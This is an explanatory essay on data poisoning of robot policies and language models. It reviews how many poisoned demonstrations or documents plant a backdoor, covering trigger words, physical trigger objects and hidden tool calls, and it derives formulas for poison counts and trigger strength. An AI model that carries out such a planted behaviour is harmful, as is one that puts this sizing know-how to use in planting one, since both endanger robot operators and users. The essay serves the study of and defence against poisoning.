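# How many poisoned demonstrations it takes to compromise a robot policy trained on large data mixtures

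## Poisoned demonstrations and how their number is measured

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting a machine-learning model through its training data. In robotics, that data consists mostly of demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot arm carrying out a task, usually while a person steers it. A policy is a model trained on these recordings to turn camera images, a written instruction and the robot's joint positions into motor commands. Demonstrations are slow and expensive to collect, so developers increasingly pool them from many laboratories, robots and volunteers, and can rarely vouch for every contributor. Someone who adds recordings to the pool can plant a hidden fault in every policy trained on it. The threat from one dishonest contributor depends on how many recordings this takes and whether that number grows with the size of the pool.

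### Learning by imitation

The usual training method is behaviour cloning, which is imitation in a very literal sense. A demonstration, or episode, consists of many time steps, each pairing an observation with the action that the operator took next. Training goes through these pairs and adjusts the policy's parameters so that the recorded action becomes more probable. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of the field, write the quantity to minimise as

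L(θ) = −E [ Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | o₁…oₜ, l) ]

Here π_θ is the policy with parameters θ, aₜ is the recorded action at time step t, o₁…oₜ are the observations up to that step, l is the instruction, and E is the average over the demonstrations in the training set. The formula has no term for whether an action was sensible or safe, so a policy trained on a recording of an arm dropping a cup learns to drop cups.

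Most poisoning research on robots concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA is a robot policy built on a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text from the web to connect pictures with words. Developers add a component that turns the network's internal representation into motor commands. OpenVLA, an open model with seven billion parameters, produces commands one token at a time, much as a language model produces text. Another widely used VLA, π0, transforms random noise into a sequence of continuous commands.

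Robot data enters training at two stages. Developers first train the network on a large mixture of source datasets; OpenVLA's developers used 970,000 episodes from the pooled collection Open X-Embodiment. A user then fine-tunes the network on a much smaller set of demonstrations of particular tasks on a particular robot, often by training a small number of added weights and leaving the rest frozen. An attacker could poison the data at either stage. A poisoned demonstration in the mixture is one among perhaps a million, many of them from robots that look and move differently, whereas one in the fine-tuning set is among a few hundred recordings of much the same scene, and training passes over each of them many times.

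### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears. The trigger can be a word in the instruction, a mark in the camera image, an object on the table or an unusual starting posture of the arm. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) define a backdoored policy by two conditions in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*. On ordinary inputs, its error rate must stay at or below a tolerated level σ, because nobody would deploy a policy that failed all its ordinary tests. With the trigger present, it must produce the attacker's behaviour at a rate of at least γ.

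In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) fine-tuned a small VLA to pick up a Lego brick and place it on a square. They added three poisoned demonstrations to 320 honest ones. In the poisoned demonstrations, the instruction began with an invented command word and the recorded action was always the same fixed pose. The resulting policy placed the brick about as often as an unpoisoned one when given a plain instruction, but the arm locked into a fixed posture when given the command word.

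In a data-only attack, the attacker contributes recordings but does not control how anyone trains on them. Some researchers study a stronger attacker who also runs the training, so their counts of poisoned demonstrations apply to a different problem.

### Three ways the required number could scale

A training mixture with N clean demonstrations and m poisoned ones has a poison count of m and a poisoning rate of m/(N + m). Let m* be the smallest poison count at which the backdoor works to a chosen standard. The dispute is over how m* depends on N.

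Under the fixed-fraction hypothesis, the number of poisoned demonstrations needed, m*, is proportional to the number of clean ones, N, so m* = aN. If a backdoor needs a poisoning rate r, then a = r/(1 − r), which is close to r when r is small. Under the near-constant hypothesis, m* = c, whatever the size of the dataset. Between these two cases, m* could be proportional to N^b, with b between 0 and 1, so that the count grows more slowly than the dataset and the required rate falls as N^(b−1). The fixed fraction would hold if clean demonstrations weakened the backdoor in proportion to their number, and the constant would hold if they did not weaken it.

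Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise language models whose clean training data differed in size more than twentyfold. Language model researchers had long assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed fraction of the training data. Bühler and Schutera call it an open question whether a similar result holds for large robot datasets.

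If every run uses the same amount of clean data, the count and share of poisoned demonstrations rise and fall together, so an experiment has to vary them separately to show which one determines whether the attack works. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in language models that call software tools, did this across 161 training runs, with between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples acquired the backdoor, however small the clean set, and there was no steady trend with the poisoned share. The result supports measuring poison by count rather than share, but the clean data varied only by a factor of four, so it doesn't show whether the same holds when the clean data grows a thousandfold.

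### From percentages to recordings

Most robot-poisoning figures come from LIBERO, a simulated tabletop manipulation benchmark that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next. VLA researchers use four of its suites. In Spatial, the robot must use position to tell which of two identical bowls to put on a plate. Object varies the thing to pick up, Goal varies what to do with a fixed set of objects, and tasks in Long require several actions in sequence. Each suite has ten tasks, each with 50 demonstrations that human experts recorded by steering the simulated arm. A suite therefore has 500 demonstrations, and the four together have 2,000.

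The versions researchers use are often smaller. *DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 432 episodes for Spatial, and *Libra-VLA* (2026) reports 1,693 episodes for the whole training set, or about 42 per task.

In a dataset of a few hundred demonstrations, a small percentage is only a few recordings. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, poisoned 1% of the Spatial suite by replacing five of its 500 demonstrations. When Zhou and colleagues lowered their rate to 2%, each task still received one malicious demonstration, but at 1% only half the tasks received any. The lowest rate that Xu and colleagues tested, 0.31%, is 1.3 of 432 episodes, which means one or at most two. In a dataset of a million demonstrations, 1% is 10,000, and producing that many would take a data-collection campaign.

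Suppose that five poisoned demonstrations suffice in a dataset of 500. The table shows how many would be needed in larger datasets under each hypothesis. Its entries are calculated from the formulas, not measured, and the exponent ½ is only an illustration.

| Demonstrations in the dataset | Fixed fraction (1%) | In between (b = ½) | Near-constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (one LIBERO suite) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
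| 2,000 (four suites) | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 22,900 (a community collection) | 229 | 34 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 (a large mixture) | 10,000 | 224 | 5 |

The third row corresponds to a real collection, the community datasets of the open-source robotics platform LeRobot. Bühler and Schutera projected that an attacker would need to contribute about 230 episodes to it. They assumed a fixed fraction, applying the 1% rate from their own small experiment, whereas assuming a constant count would have given three episodes.

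The four robot studies don't show which column is right, because none of them enlarged the clean set independently of the poison. Zhou and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, Bühler and Schutera, and Huang and colleagues each either varied the amount of poison or held it at one level.

### Episodes, time steps and chunks

Even the percentages do not always measure the same thing. A rate over episodes counts a whole recording as poisoned if the attacker altered any part of it. Xu and colleagues, whose attack makes the gripper open when a red mark appears in the image, report rates over episodes and note that the corresponding rate over time steps is about half as large. This is presumably because the attack alters the data only after the gripper has closed on something. The altered labels all come from frames in which the gripper was closed, so the rate would be higher again if measured over closed-gripper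 frames alone.

Current policies usually predict an action chunk from a single observation. A chunk is a run of consecutive future actions that the robot carries out before it takes another observation. Training cuts each demonstration into overlapping windows of the chunk's length, and every window is a training sample. Xu and colleagues used chunks of eight actions. Their 432 episodes contain 52,970 frames, or about 123 each, which gives about 115 complete windows per demonstration. Episodes in the LeRobot collection average about 463 frames, which would give more than 450 windows at the same chunk length. A single poisoned demonstration can therefore add hundreds of poisoned samples to training.

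Those samples are far from independent. Neighbouring windows share seven of their eight actions, so if an attacker changed the label of one isolated time step, different windows could teach the policy conflicting actions for the same situation. Xu and colleagues changed a block of eight consecutive steps to avoid this. In Bühler and Schutera's experiment, the poisoned episodes supplied many samples but very little variety, because each episode showed one still observation from start to finish, always paired with the same pose.

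This also makes comparison with language models awkward. The poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, and a language model is trained to predict each token in turn. Documents and demonstrations both contain many training examples, and there is no obvious way to convert a number of documents into an equivalent number of demonstrations.

Training also returns to the same material. Call each occasion on which it samples a time step from a poisoned demonstration an exposure. If training draws S samples evenly from demonstrations of equal length, the expected number of exposures is

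E = S · m/(N + m)

In the runs that Huang and colleagues made for comparison with OpenVLA-OFT, a faster variant of OpenVLA, training took 50,000 steps of eight samples each. With five poisoned demonstrations in 500, I calculate roughly 4,000 exposures, though nobody measured this figure either. The formula also shows that "more clean data" is ambiguous, because its effect on exposures depends on whether S also grows. If N grows tenfold and S stays the same, the exposures from a fixed number of poisoned demonstrations fall by almost a factor of ten. If S grows in proportion to N, so that training passes over each demonstration as often as before, the exposures do not change.

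### What counts as compromised

The required number also depends on the attacker's goal. The weakest goal is to make the robot fail its proper task when the trigger is present. The triggered failure rate is the share of episodes with the trigger in which this happens. Xu and colleagues had a narrower goal and counted a success whenever the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds of the trigger's appearance, regardless of what the arm did afterwards.

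The most demanding standard is the target success rate, the share of triggered episodes in which the robot completes a task chosen by the attacker. Huang and colleagues counted a success only if the arm approached the trigger object, grasped it, lifted it, carried it to a chosen place and released it, and the object then stayed still for twelve consecutive time steps. Zhou and colleagues add an intermediate grade for episodes in which the robot goes for the attacker's object but does not complete the task.

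The same policy can count as compromised by one of these standards and not by another. Huang and colleagues re-ran Zhou and colleagues' attack on OpenVLA-OFT in the Goal suite at a 1% poisoning rate, or five demonstrations. With the trigger in view, the robot failed its proper task in 94.2% of episodes but completed the attacker's task in only 35.6%. Five demonstrations were therefore enough to stop the robot from doing its task, but not to steer it reliably.

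Failure rates also need a baseline, because policies fail even without an attack. In tests by Huang and colleagues, unpoisoned OpenVLA failed an average of 32.3% of episodes with the trigger present, and 56% in the Long suite. The average for unpoisoned OpenVLA-OFT was 5.8%. An unfamiliar trigger can also lower the success rate of an unpoisoned policy. Bühler and Schutera's unpoisoned policy succeeded about half the time on plain instructions and 27.8% of the time when the instructions contained the invented word, which was not in its training data. Part of any drop after poisoning is therefore due to the word itself.

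The attacker's access to training can matter more than any of this. In their own method, Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who runs the fine-tuning, adjusts the trigger object's appearance to suit the model, and trains a separate set of weights on the poisoned demonstrations. With five poisoned demonstrations in the Spatial suite, this method reached a target success rate of 86.4% on OpenVLA-OFT. Zhou and colleagues' attack, which only mixes poisoned demonstrations with clean ones, reached 7.6% at the same poisoning rate. A volunteer who uploads recordings to a shared pool has only the access that the second attack requires.

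## The language-model experiments that found a near-constant number

The evidence for a near-constant count comes from text, which is plentiful enough for experimenters to increase the clean data a hundredfold while keeping the amount of poison fixed. Before 2025, researchers usually stated the size of such attacks as a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters. They poisoned the data for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict web text. They tried to make the models produce gibberish (a denial-of-service attack), adopt chosen beliefs, obey harmful requests or leak their prompts. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training, the later stage that turns a raw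 model into a chatbot. The denial-of-service attack persisted even at 0.001%.

If an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, larger models would be harder to attack, because developers train them on more text. A common rule, named after the Chinchilla model, is 20 training tokens per parameter. A model with 13 billion parameters would then train on 260 billion tokens, and poisoning 0.1% of them would take about 155,000 documents of the average length that Souly and colleagues later used (a calculated figure). But Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on the same number of tokens, so their 0.1% was also a fixed amount of poison, and their runs could not show whether the share or the amount mattered.

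*Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen et al., 2024) had concluded that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. A larger model learns more from each example, including the poisoned ones. Nobody knew whether this would outweigh the effect of additional clean data when a developer enlarged the model and its clean data together.

### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that number of tokens, to vary the amount of clean data without changing the model. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They trained each of these eight combinations of model and dataset size with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in at random positions, and repeated every run with three random seeds, for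 a total of 72 models.

The researchers chose the denial-of-service attack because they could measure it without any post-training. Each poisoned document was ordinary text that turned into random tokens after a trigger phrase. To test a model, they had it continue 300 unseen passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable a text's tokens are, so gibberish scores high. They treated a perplexity increase of more than 50 as a sign that the backdoor worked.

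The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250, when perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training set and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Anthropic, one of the institutions behind the study, published curves of the attack's progress through training. With 500 poisoned documents, perplexity began to climb after about a fifth to a quarter of training at all four model sizes. With 250, it began to climb about 45% of the way through training for the 2-billion-parameter model, 55 to 60% for the two larger models, and about 75% for the smallest. The smallest model also ended with the weakest backdoor, although poison made up the largest share of its data. If dilution decided the outcome, that model should have been the easiest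 to compromise.

In the comparison across model sizes, the clean data grows with the model. Larger models may be more sensitive to poisoned documents, which could hide some dilution by the extra clean data, a possibility Souly and colleagues acknowledge. They avoid this problem in runs that keep model size fixed and use half or double the
 clean text. In those runs, the backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents regardless of the amount of clean text, though that amount varied only fourfold. The fixed-size result matters for robots because a laboratory can add demonstrations without enlarging its network.

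Training also went through the text only once, so a fixed number of poisoned documents meant a fixed number of exposures to them, however large the corpus. The experiments don't show what happens when a developer enlarges the dataset but keeps the length of training fixed.

### More clean data for the same model

Souly and colleagues also ran tests on existing models, which took less compute and let them vary the amount of clean data over a wider range. One set used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. They resumed training from the halfway point and planted a different behaviour, a switch from English to German after the trigger. This is harder for the model than producing gibberish, since the output has to remain coherent.

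One experiment varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5% across runs of 300 training steps. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on. For a given number of poisoned samples, the attack worked about as well at lower rates, even though those models had trained on far more clean text. Another experiment started from checkpoints at 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each only on poisoned batches, at the same learning rate. All three models acquired the backdoor after about four batches, although the last had already trained on four times as much clean text as the first.

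They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made very little difference. However, the researchers always included as many refused harmful requests as poisoned ones, so the clean data that grew a hundredfold consisted of harmless instructions. The experiment therefore doesn't test the effect of adding more harmful requests without the trigger, which are the examples that most directly oppose the backdoor.

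The tests on GPT-3.5-turbo, run through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, are stronger in this respect. The clean data was questions with English answers, and the poisoned data was questions with the trigger and German answers, so every added clean example showed the normal form of the behaviour under attack. With 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples in total, the attack's success rate passed 80% at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is 5 to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest. Souly and colleagues ran most of these settings two or three times, but many of the largest only once.

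### How constant is near-constant?

Souly and colleagues searched by computer for simple formulas that fitted their results. For the German-switching test on GPT-3.5 they obtained

A = (2/n)^(0.9^m)

where A is the attack's success rate, n the number of training examples and m the poison count. Taking logarithms and solving for m gives

m = ln[ ln(n/2) / ln(1/A) ] / ln(1/0.9)

The required count therefore grows very slowly, roughly as log log n. For a success rate of 80%, the fitted formula implies about 17% more poison when the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and about 35% more when it grows from 1,000 to a billion. A billion examples is far outside the tested range, and Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same points. Their formula for Pythia does not include dataset size.

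It is safer to calculate how much growth the measured thresholds allow. Suppose again that the required count is proportional to N^b, where b = 1 means a fixed fraction and b = 0 means a constant number. In the GPT-3.5 test, the requirement stayed between 50 and 90 while the dataset grew a hundredfold, so b can be at most about 0.13. In pretraining, the requirement was between 100 and 250 while the clean text grew about 22-fold, so b could be up to about 0.3. These bounds are calculated from the thresholds, not reported by the study, and the pretraining bound also includes any reduction in the required count due to the larger models.

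An exponent of 0.3 would still matter, because a dataset a thousand times larger would need about eight times as much poison. Under the fixed-fraction hypothesis it would need a thousand times as much, which both sets of experiments rule out for the behaviours and training methods they cover.

### Gradient steps and learning rates

The near-constant number depends on how densely the poisoned samples are packed into training batches. At each step, training averages the parameter changes computed from a batch of examples and applies the result. In the Pythia experiments, poisoned samples made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch, and the attack needed more of them in total when the share was higher. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data. A hundred poisoned samples produce only one update if they share a batch, but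 a hundred successive updates if each is in a separate batch.

They offer this as a hypothesis, and the number of updates can't be the whole explanation. When entire batches were poisoned, about four updates were enough, but those updates contained about 4,000 poisoned samples, calculated from Pythia's batch size. An update evidently has more effect when most of its batch is poisoned. Concentrating poison this way is unlikely to matter much in a real pretraining attack, because a few hundred documents scattered through a web-sized corpus will seldom land in the same batch.

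Demonstrations are also hard to compare with documents because training may use them a different number of times. In the GPT-3.5 runs, which used batches of one example and a single pass, 50 to 90 poisoned examples meant 50 to 90 poisoned updates. By calculation, assuming even sampling, the five poisoned demonstrations in the OpenVLA-OFT comparison described earlier would have contributed to nearly 3,900 updates. Training therefore makes much more use of five demonstrations than of 50 documents, despite their smaller number.

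The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, affected the number of poisoned examples needed more than the amount of clean data did. When Souly and colleagues lowered a multiplier on the learning rate from 16 to 1 on GPT-3.5, with 1,000 training examples, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. A hundredfold increase in clean data had changed the number needed by less than a factor of two. Llama also needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates. A figure such as 250 therefore depends on the training recipe, and another recipe could have a different threshold that is just as insensitive to dataset size.

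The order of the data also mattered. In the Llama runs, the attack worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through training. When they all came at the end, 100 were enough but 20 were not, and the attack needed more of them after 10,000 clean examples than after 1,000. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation, but they suspect that the clean fine-tuning moved the model's weights to a point from which the planted behaviour was harder to learn. Earlier clean training made no difference in the Pythia checkpoints, but the Llama result is a reason to doubt that this is true in general.

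### Clean training after the poison

Clean data had a clearer effect when it came after the poison. Souly and colleagues continued training their backdoored Pythia models on only clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the success rate slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison, even among models that had all started near 100%. In one run with five poisoned batches, it fell quickly at first and then more and more slowly, in a roughly logarithmic curve. When Llama was trained on all the poison first and then on 100,000 clean examples, the success rate dropped to nearly zero.

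Training directly against the planted behaviour worked faster. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models that they had poisoned with 90 or 180 examples out of 10,000, using German questions with English answers. A hundred such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. Similar training removed the backdoor from Pythia almost completely. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted could not choose the corrective examples so precisely.

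When a dataset is shuffled, the model sees poisoned samples throughout training, with no long stretch of clean data between them. Adding clean data to the pool therefore differs from training on clean data afterwards. Robot developers often do the latter when they take a policy trained on a large mixture and fine-tune it on their own demonstrations. The number of poisoned demonstrations needed to compromise the original policy may be too small for the compromise to last through fine-tuning.

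### Harder behaviours

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they planted only simple behaviours and did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training. They leave open whether the number of poisoned samples needed grows with the complexity of what the model has to learn. Anthropic adds that the pattern may not hold for models larger than 13 billion parameters, and that earlier researchers had found behaviours such as writing insecure code harder to plant than producing gibberish.

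Fine-tuning studies suggest that the number of poisoned examples needed depends heavily on the behaviour being taught. In *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that make a model bring up a chosen kind of name or date, ten poisoned examples were often enough to teach a model to insert years or places in general. The ten examples for years contained seven different years, and the models produced 39 on average. The models did not generalise in this way with people's names, which the researchers attribute to the number and variety of names. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the effect levelled off at 50 poisoned examples, but the researchers call their thresholds specific to one small model, one dataset and 200 training steps.

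The hidden tool call in *SilentCall* needed at least 750 poisoned examples, and success became common only from about 1,000, more than ten times the number that made GPT-3.5 switch to German. The models and training methods also differed, so the difference in behaviour may not explain the whole gap. Chance had a large effect near the threshold. Four runs on the same data mixture, differing only in their random seed, ended with success rates between 23% and 99.7%, despite almost identical training losses. A single run at a given poison count is therefore weak evidence of where the threshold lies.

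Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of the open questions in pretraining, reported in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, poisoning only the pretraining text, and then used a full sequence of clean post-training to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. The planted behaviour was to run an attacker's command when the agent met the trigger. They counted a prompt as a success if the command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts, a generous standard.

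Attacks with 250 poisoned documents failed at all three model sizes. With 50,000 documents and a rare string as the trigger, the success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, and the middle model had a lower success rate in all three of its runs with a greater share of poison, so much of the variation is probably noise. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, which works out to roughly 500,000 documents, a trigger that occurs in ordinary requests worked on 92.7% of prompts for the largest model and 13.1% for the smallest. All three models trained on the same amount of text at that rate, so the difference supports Bowen and colleagues' conclusion about model size.

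The failure at 250 documents in Hu and colleagues' experiments shows that 250 is not enough for every attack. An attack that has to produce a specific action and survive extensive later training can need hundreds or thousands of times more. The failure doesn't refute a near-constant count, because Hu and colleagues did not look for the smallest number of documents that works or test whether that number changes with the size of the corpus.

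### Where the share still matters

Other kinds of damage depend on the poisoning rate. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a model becomes at predicting ordinary text when part of its training data is corrupt. The relative increase in perplexity followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoning rate and C and a depend on the model and on how long it has trained. They did not test backdoors. Both findings could hold for the same model, with the backdoor depending on the number of poisoned examples and the general loss of quality depending on their share of the training data.

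Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tried to make models prefer one company to another without using a trigger. They held the poisoning rate fixed across models from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Larger models trained on more text, so the amount of poison grew twentyfold, but the effect before post-training stayed roughly the same, particularly at the higher rates. If only the count mattered, the effect should have grown, unless it was already near its ceiling. Dilution may matter more here than in attacks that use a trigger, because clean text often discusses companies but almost never contains an attacker's trigger. Unlike Hu and colleagues, they found that larger models kept less of the effect after clean fine-tuning.

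A theoretical analysis suggests that the poisoned share of the data has a weak effect even for backdoors. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) analyses a single artificial neuron trained on two overlapping clusters of points, with a trigger added to some of them. The required trigger strength is proportional to π^(−1/2), where π is the poisoned share, when the model cannot learn new features, and to π^(−1/4) when it can. These exponents imply that a share a thousand times smaller requires a trigger about 32 times stronger in the first case and 5.6 times stronger in the second. The paper presents this as a mechanism for the near-constant count, but its equations still depend on the share, and it leaves training on finite datasets to future work.

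Clean data can also help an attacker. In *SilentCall*, when poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 models that acquired the backdoor misfired on at most 2% of ordinary requests. When poisoned examples did outnumber clean ones, only 7 of 27 misfired that rarely. The clean examples had taught the model when not to misbehave, which keeps a backdoor hidden. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which adding clean data made a poison stronger, though the attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples.

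## When clean data weakens a poison and when it does not

Clean demonstrations can weaken a planted behaviour by showing the policy what to do when the trigger is present. They can also weaken it by taking up places in training that poisoned demonstrations would otherwise fill. A model small enough to solve by hand separates these two effects. The number of poisoned demonstrations needed to compromise this model is either constant or a fixed fraction of the training data, depending on how a developer trains it.

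### A policy with one extra feature

Suppose a policy computes a single number, such as how far to open the gripper, from a weighted sum:

action = w·x + vz

The vector x stands for the ordinary features of the scene and w for their weights. The extra feature z equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and its weight v starts at zero. In the poisoned demonstrations, the recorded action is the correct action plus a fixed shift d, so the policy has fully learned the backdoor when v = d.

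Training reduces the squared error between the policy's action and the recorded action a, which is ½(w·x + vz − a)². Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the slope of this error. For v, the slope is

z(w·x + vz − a)

In a clean demonstration without the trigger, z is 0, so the slope is 0 no matter how wrong the policy's action is. Even a million such demonstrations would not change the value of v set by three poisoned ones.

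In a poisoned demonstration z is 1. If the ordinary weights already give the proper action, the slope is v − d, and each exposure closes a fraction η of the remaining gap, where η is the learning rate. After E exposures,

v = d[1 − (1 − η)^E]

The backdoor reaches 90% of its full strength after about 2,300 exposures at a learning rate of 0.001, and after about 23,000 at 0.0001. Training in batches of B samples divides the effect of each sample by B, so the backdoor needs B times as many exposures. It forms once the exposures reach a threshold E*, which depends on the training recipe but not on the number of clean demonstrations, N.

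This agrees with the language-model results in direction but not always in size. The model predicts that a learning rate sixteen times lower would require sixteen times as much poison, but Souly and colleagues measured only a four-and-a-half-fold increase on GPT-3.5. A real network also has no weight reserved for the trigger, so it has to learn to detect the trigger with weights it also uses for the clean data.

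*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor in a linear model with limited effect on the clean task, and extends the proof to networks with several layers. It cites earlier research attributing successful backdoors to orthogonality, meaning that the parameter changes for the backdoor and the clean task point in unrelated directions, so neither undoes the other.

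The attacker in that proof can make the trigger feature as strong as necessary in the one poisoned example. In the small model, the policy learns its response to a feature a hundred times as fast when the feature is ten times as large. Someone who contributes robot demonstrations can enlarge a visual mark up to a point, but can only include or omit a word in an instruction.

### Passes over the data and fixed numbers of steps

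How many poisoned demonstrations it takes to reach the threshold depends on the length of training. Suppose each demonstration has ℓ time steps and training passes over the whole dataset P times. The poisoned demonstrations then produce E = Pℓm exposures, and the required count is

m* = E*/(Pℓ)

This is the near-constant hypothesis, because N no longer appears. Souly and colleagues used a single pass in pretraining, which is the case P = 1.

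Now suppose that the developer trains for a fixed number of steps T, with B samples in each batch. Training then draws S = TB samples whatever the size of the dataset, so the exposure formula given earlier becomes

E = TBm/(N + m)

Setting E equal to the threshold gives

m* = E*N/(TB − E*)

The required number of poisoned demonstrations is now proportional to N, as the fixed-fraction hypothesis predicts, even though none of the clean demonstrations train the policy against the backdoor. The number rises only because adding clean data makes training revisit the poisoned demonstrations less often.

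The table shows the size of the effect for three poisoned demonstrations, 40,000 steps and batches of 64. All these values are assumed, and the results are calculated from them rather than measured. The last two columns give two ways to restore the roughly 23,800 exposures that occur with the smallest dataset.

| Clean demonstrations | Exposures after 40,000 steps | Steps for 23,800 exposures | Poisoned demonstrations for 23,800 exposures in 40,000 steps |
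|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 23,800 | 40,000 | 3 |
| 22,900 | 335 | 2.8 million | 215 |
| 1,000,000 | 8 | 124 million | 9,375 |

With the smallest dataset, training samples a time step from each poisoned demonstration about 7,900 times. With the largest, it samples one fewer than three times, and most of each poisoned demonstration is never used. An attack that works with three poisoned demonstrations in the smallest dataset could therefore fail in the largest even if the clean data does nothing to counteract it.

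The last row exaggerates the contrast, because a laboratory with a million demonstrations would be unlikely to stop training after sampling two or three time steps from each. It would train for longer, though not necessarily in proportion to the data. If the number of training steps grows as N^c, the required number of poisoned demonstrations grows as N^(1−c). For example, if training steps grow with the square root of the dataset size, so does the required number of poisoned demonstrations, which is halfway between the two hypotheses.

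Robot-training recipes often fix the number of training steps, as in Huang and colleagues' comparison runs, which used 50,000 steps of eight samples each. So the constant poison count from single-pass language-model training doesn't necessarily transfer to robots, even if robot policies learn triggers in the same way. The formulas also assume that training samples every demonstration equally often, which is generally not true of training on large mixtures.

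### Weight decay and triggers that occur in clean data

Longer training does not always restore the constant count. Many recipes include weight decay, a penalty that pulls every weight towards zero. Suppose training minimises the average error over the dataset plus a penalty of (λ/2)v². Clean demonstrations without the trigger still exert no pull on v, but they count in the average. The pull from the poison is therefore multiplied by its share of the data, p = m/(N + m), while the penalty stays the same. The two balance at

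v = d · p/(p + λ)

The backdoor settles at half strength when the poisoned share p equals λ, regardless of the number of poisoned demonstrations. If the penalty were added to the total error instead of the average, the balance would be v = d · m/(m + λ), and the backdoor's strength would depend on the number of poisoned demonstrations, m, rather than their share.

Training may end long before it reaches this balance. If we assume a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, a weight that the poison no longer updates shrinks by a millionth of its size at each step, or about 4% over 40,000 steps. In a short fine-tuning run, weight decay probably matters much less than the number of exposures to the poison.

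*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) solves a fuller version of the problem, with many features, randomly varying data and the same kind of penalty on an averaged loss. The model's weight on the trigger also depends on the poisoned share, and for a trigger of moderate strength it is nearly proportional to that share when the share is small.

They also found that an attacker can make the trigger too strong in training. When they poisoned 5% of the data for an image classifier and kept the trigger at a fixed strength in testing, the attack's success rose with the strength used in training, peaked and then fell. The small model behaves in the same way. If the trigger feature has the value r in the poisoned demonstrations, the balance becomes

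v = d · pr/(pr² + λ)

which is largest at r = √(λ/p). Beyond that point, a very small weight is enough to fit the poisoned data, and a trigger of ordinary strength then has little effect.

Clean data opposes the backdoor directly when it contains the trigger. Suppose that k of the clean demonstrations show the trigger together with the proper action. Each pulls v towards zero as hard as a poisoned demonstration pulls it towards d, and without weight decay the two balance at

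v = d · m/(m + k)

To bring a backdoor to 80% of full strength, an attacker needs four poisoned demonstrations for every clean one that contains the trigger. Clean demonstrations without the trigger don't change this ratio, whether there are a thousand of them or a million.

If the trigger is an invented command word, k, the number of clean demonstrations that contain it, is zero in practically any dataset. If the trigger is a red mug and one clean demonstration in 10,000 shows one, a mixture of a million contains 100 such demonstrations, and by calculation the attacker needs about 400 poisoned ones. The number of clean demonstrations with a red mug grows with the dataset, so the attacker again needs to poison a fixed fraction of it, though only 0.04%.

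Many physical triggers are harder to classify than a word or a mug. A slightly unusual arm posture is never entirely absent from clean data, because every recorded posture differs a little from the average. If z varies at random among the clean demonstrations with variance s², each one pulls slightly on v, and the effect is the same as adding s² to λ. Clean data then weakens the backdoor in proportion to the total number of clean demonstrations.

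*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* analyses this situation, which is why its equations depend on the poisoned share. In its linear version, the attack's success depends on pr², where p is the poisoned share and r is the trigger's strength. The small model also gives pr² if the trigger is as strong in use as in training. When the artificial neuron can also learn a quadratic feature, the poison creates a trigger detector. The weight on that detector and the detector's response to a triggered input both grow with r², so success depends on pr⁴.

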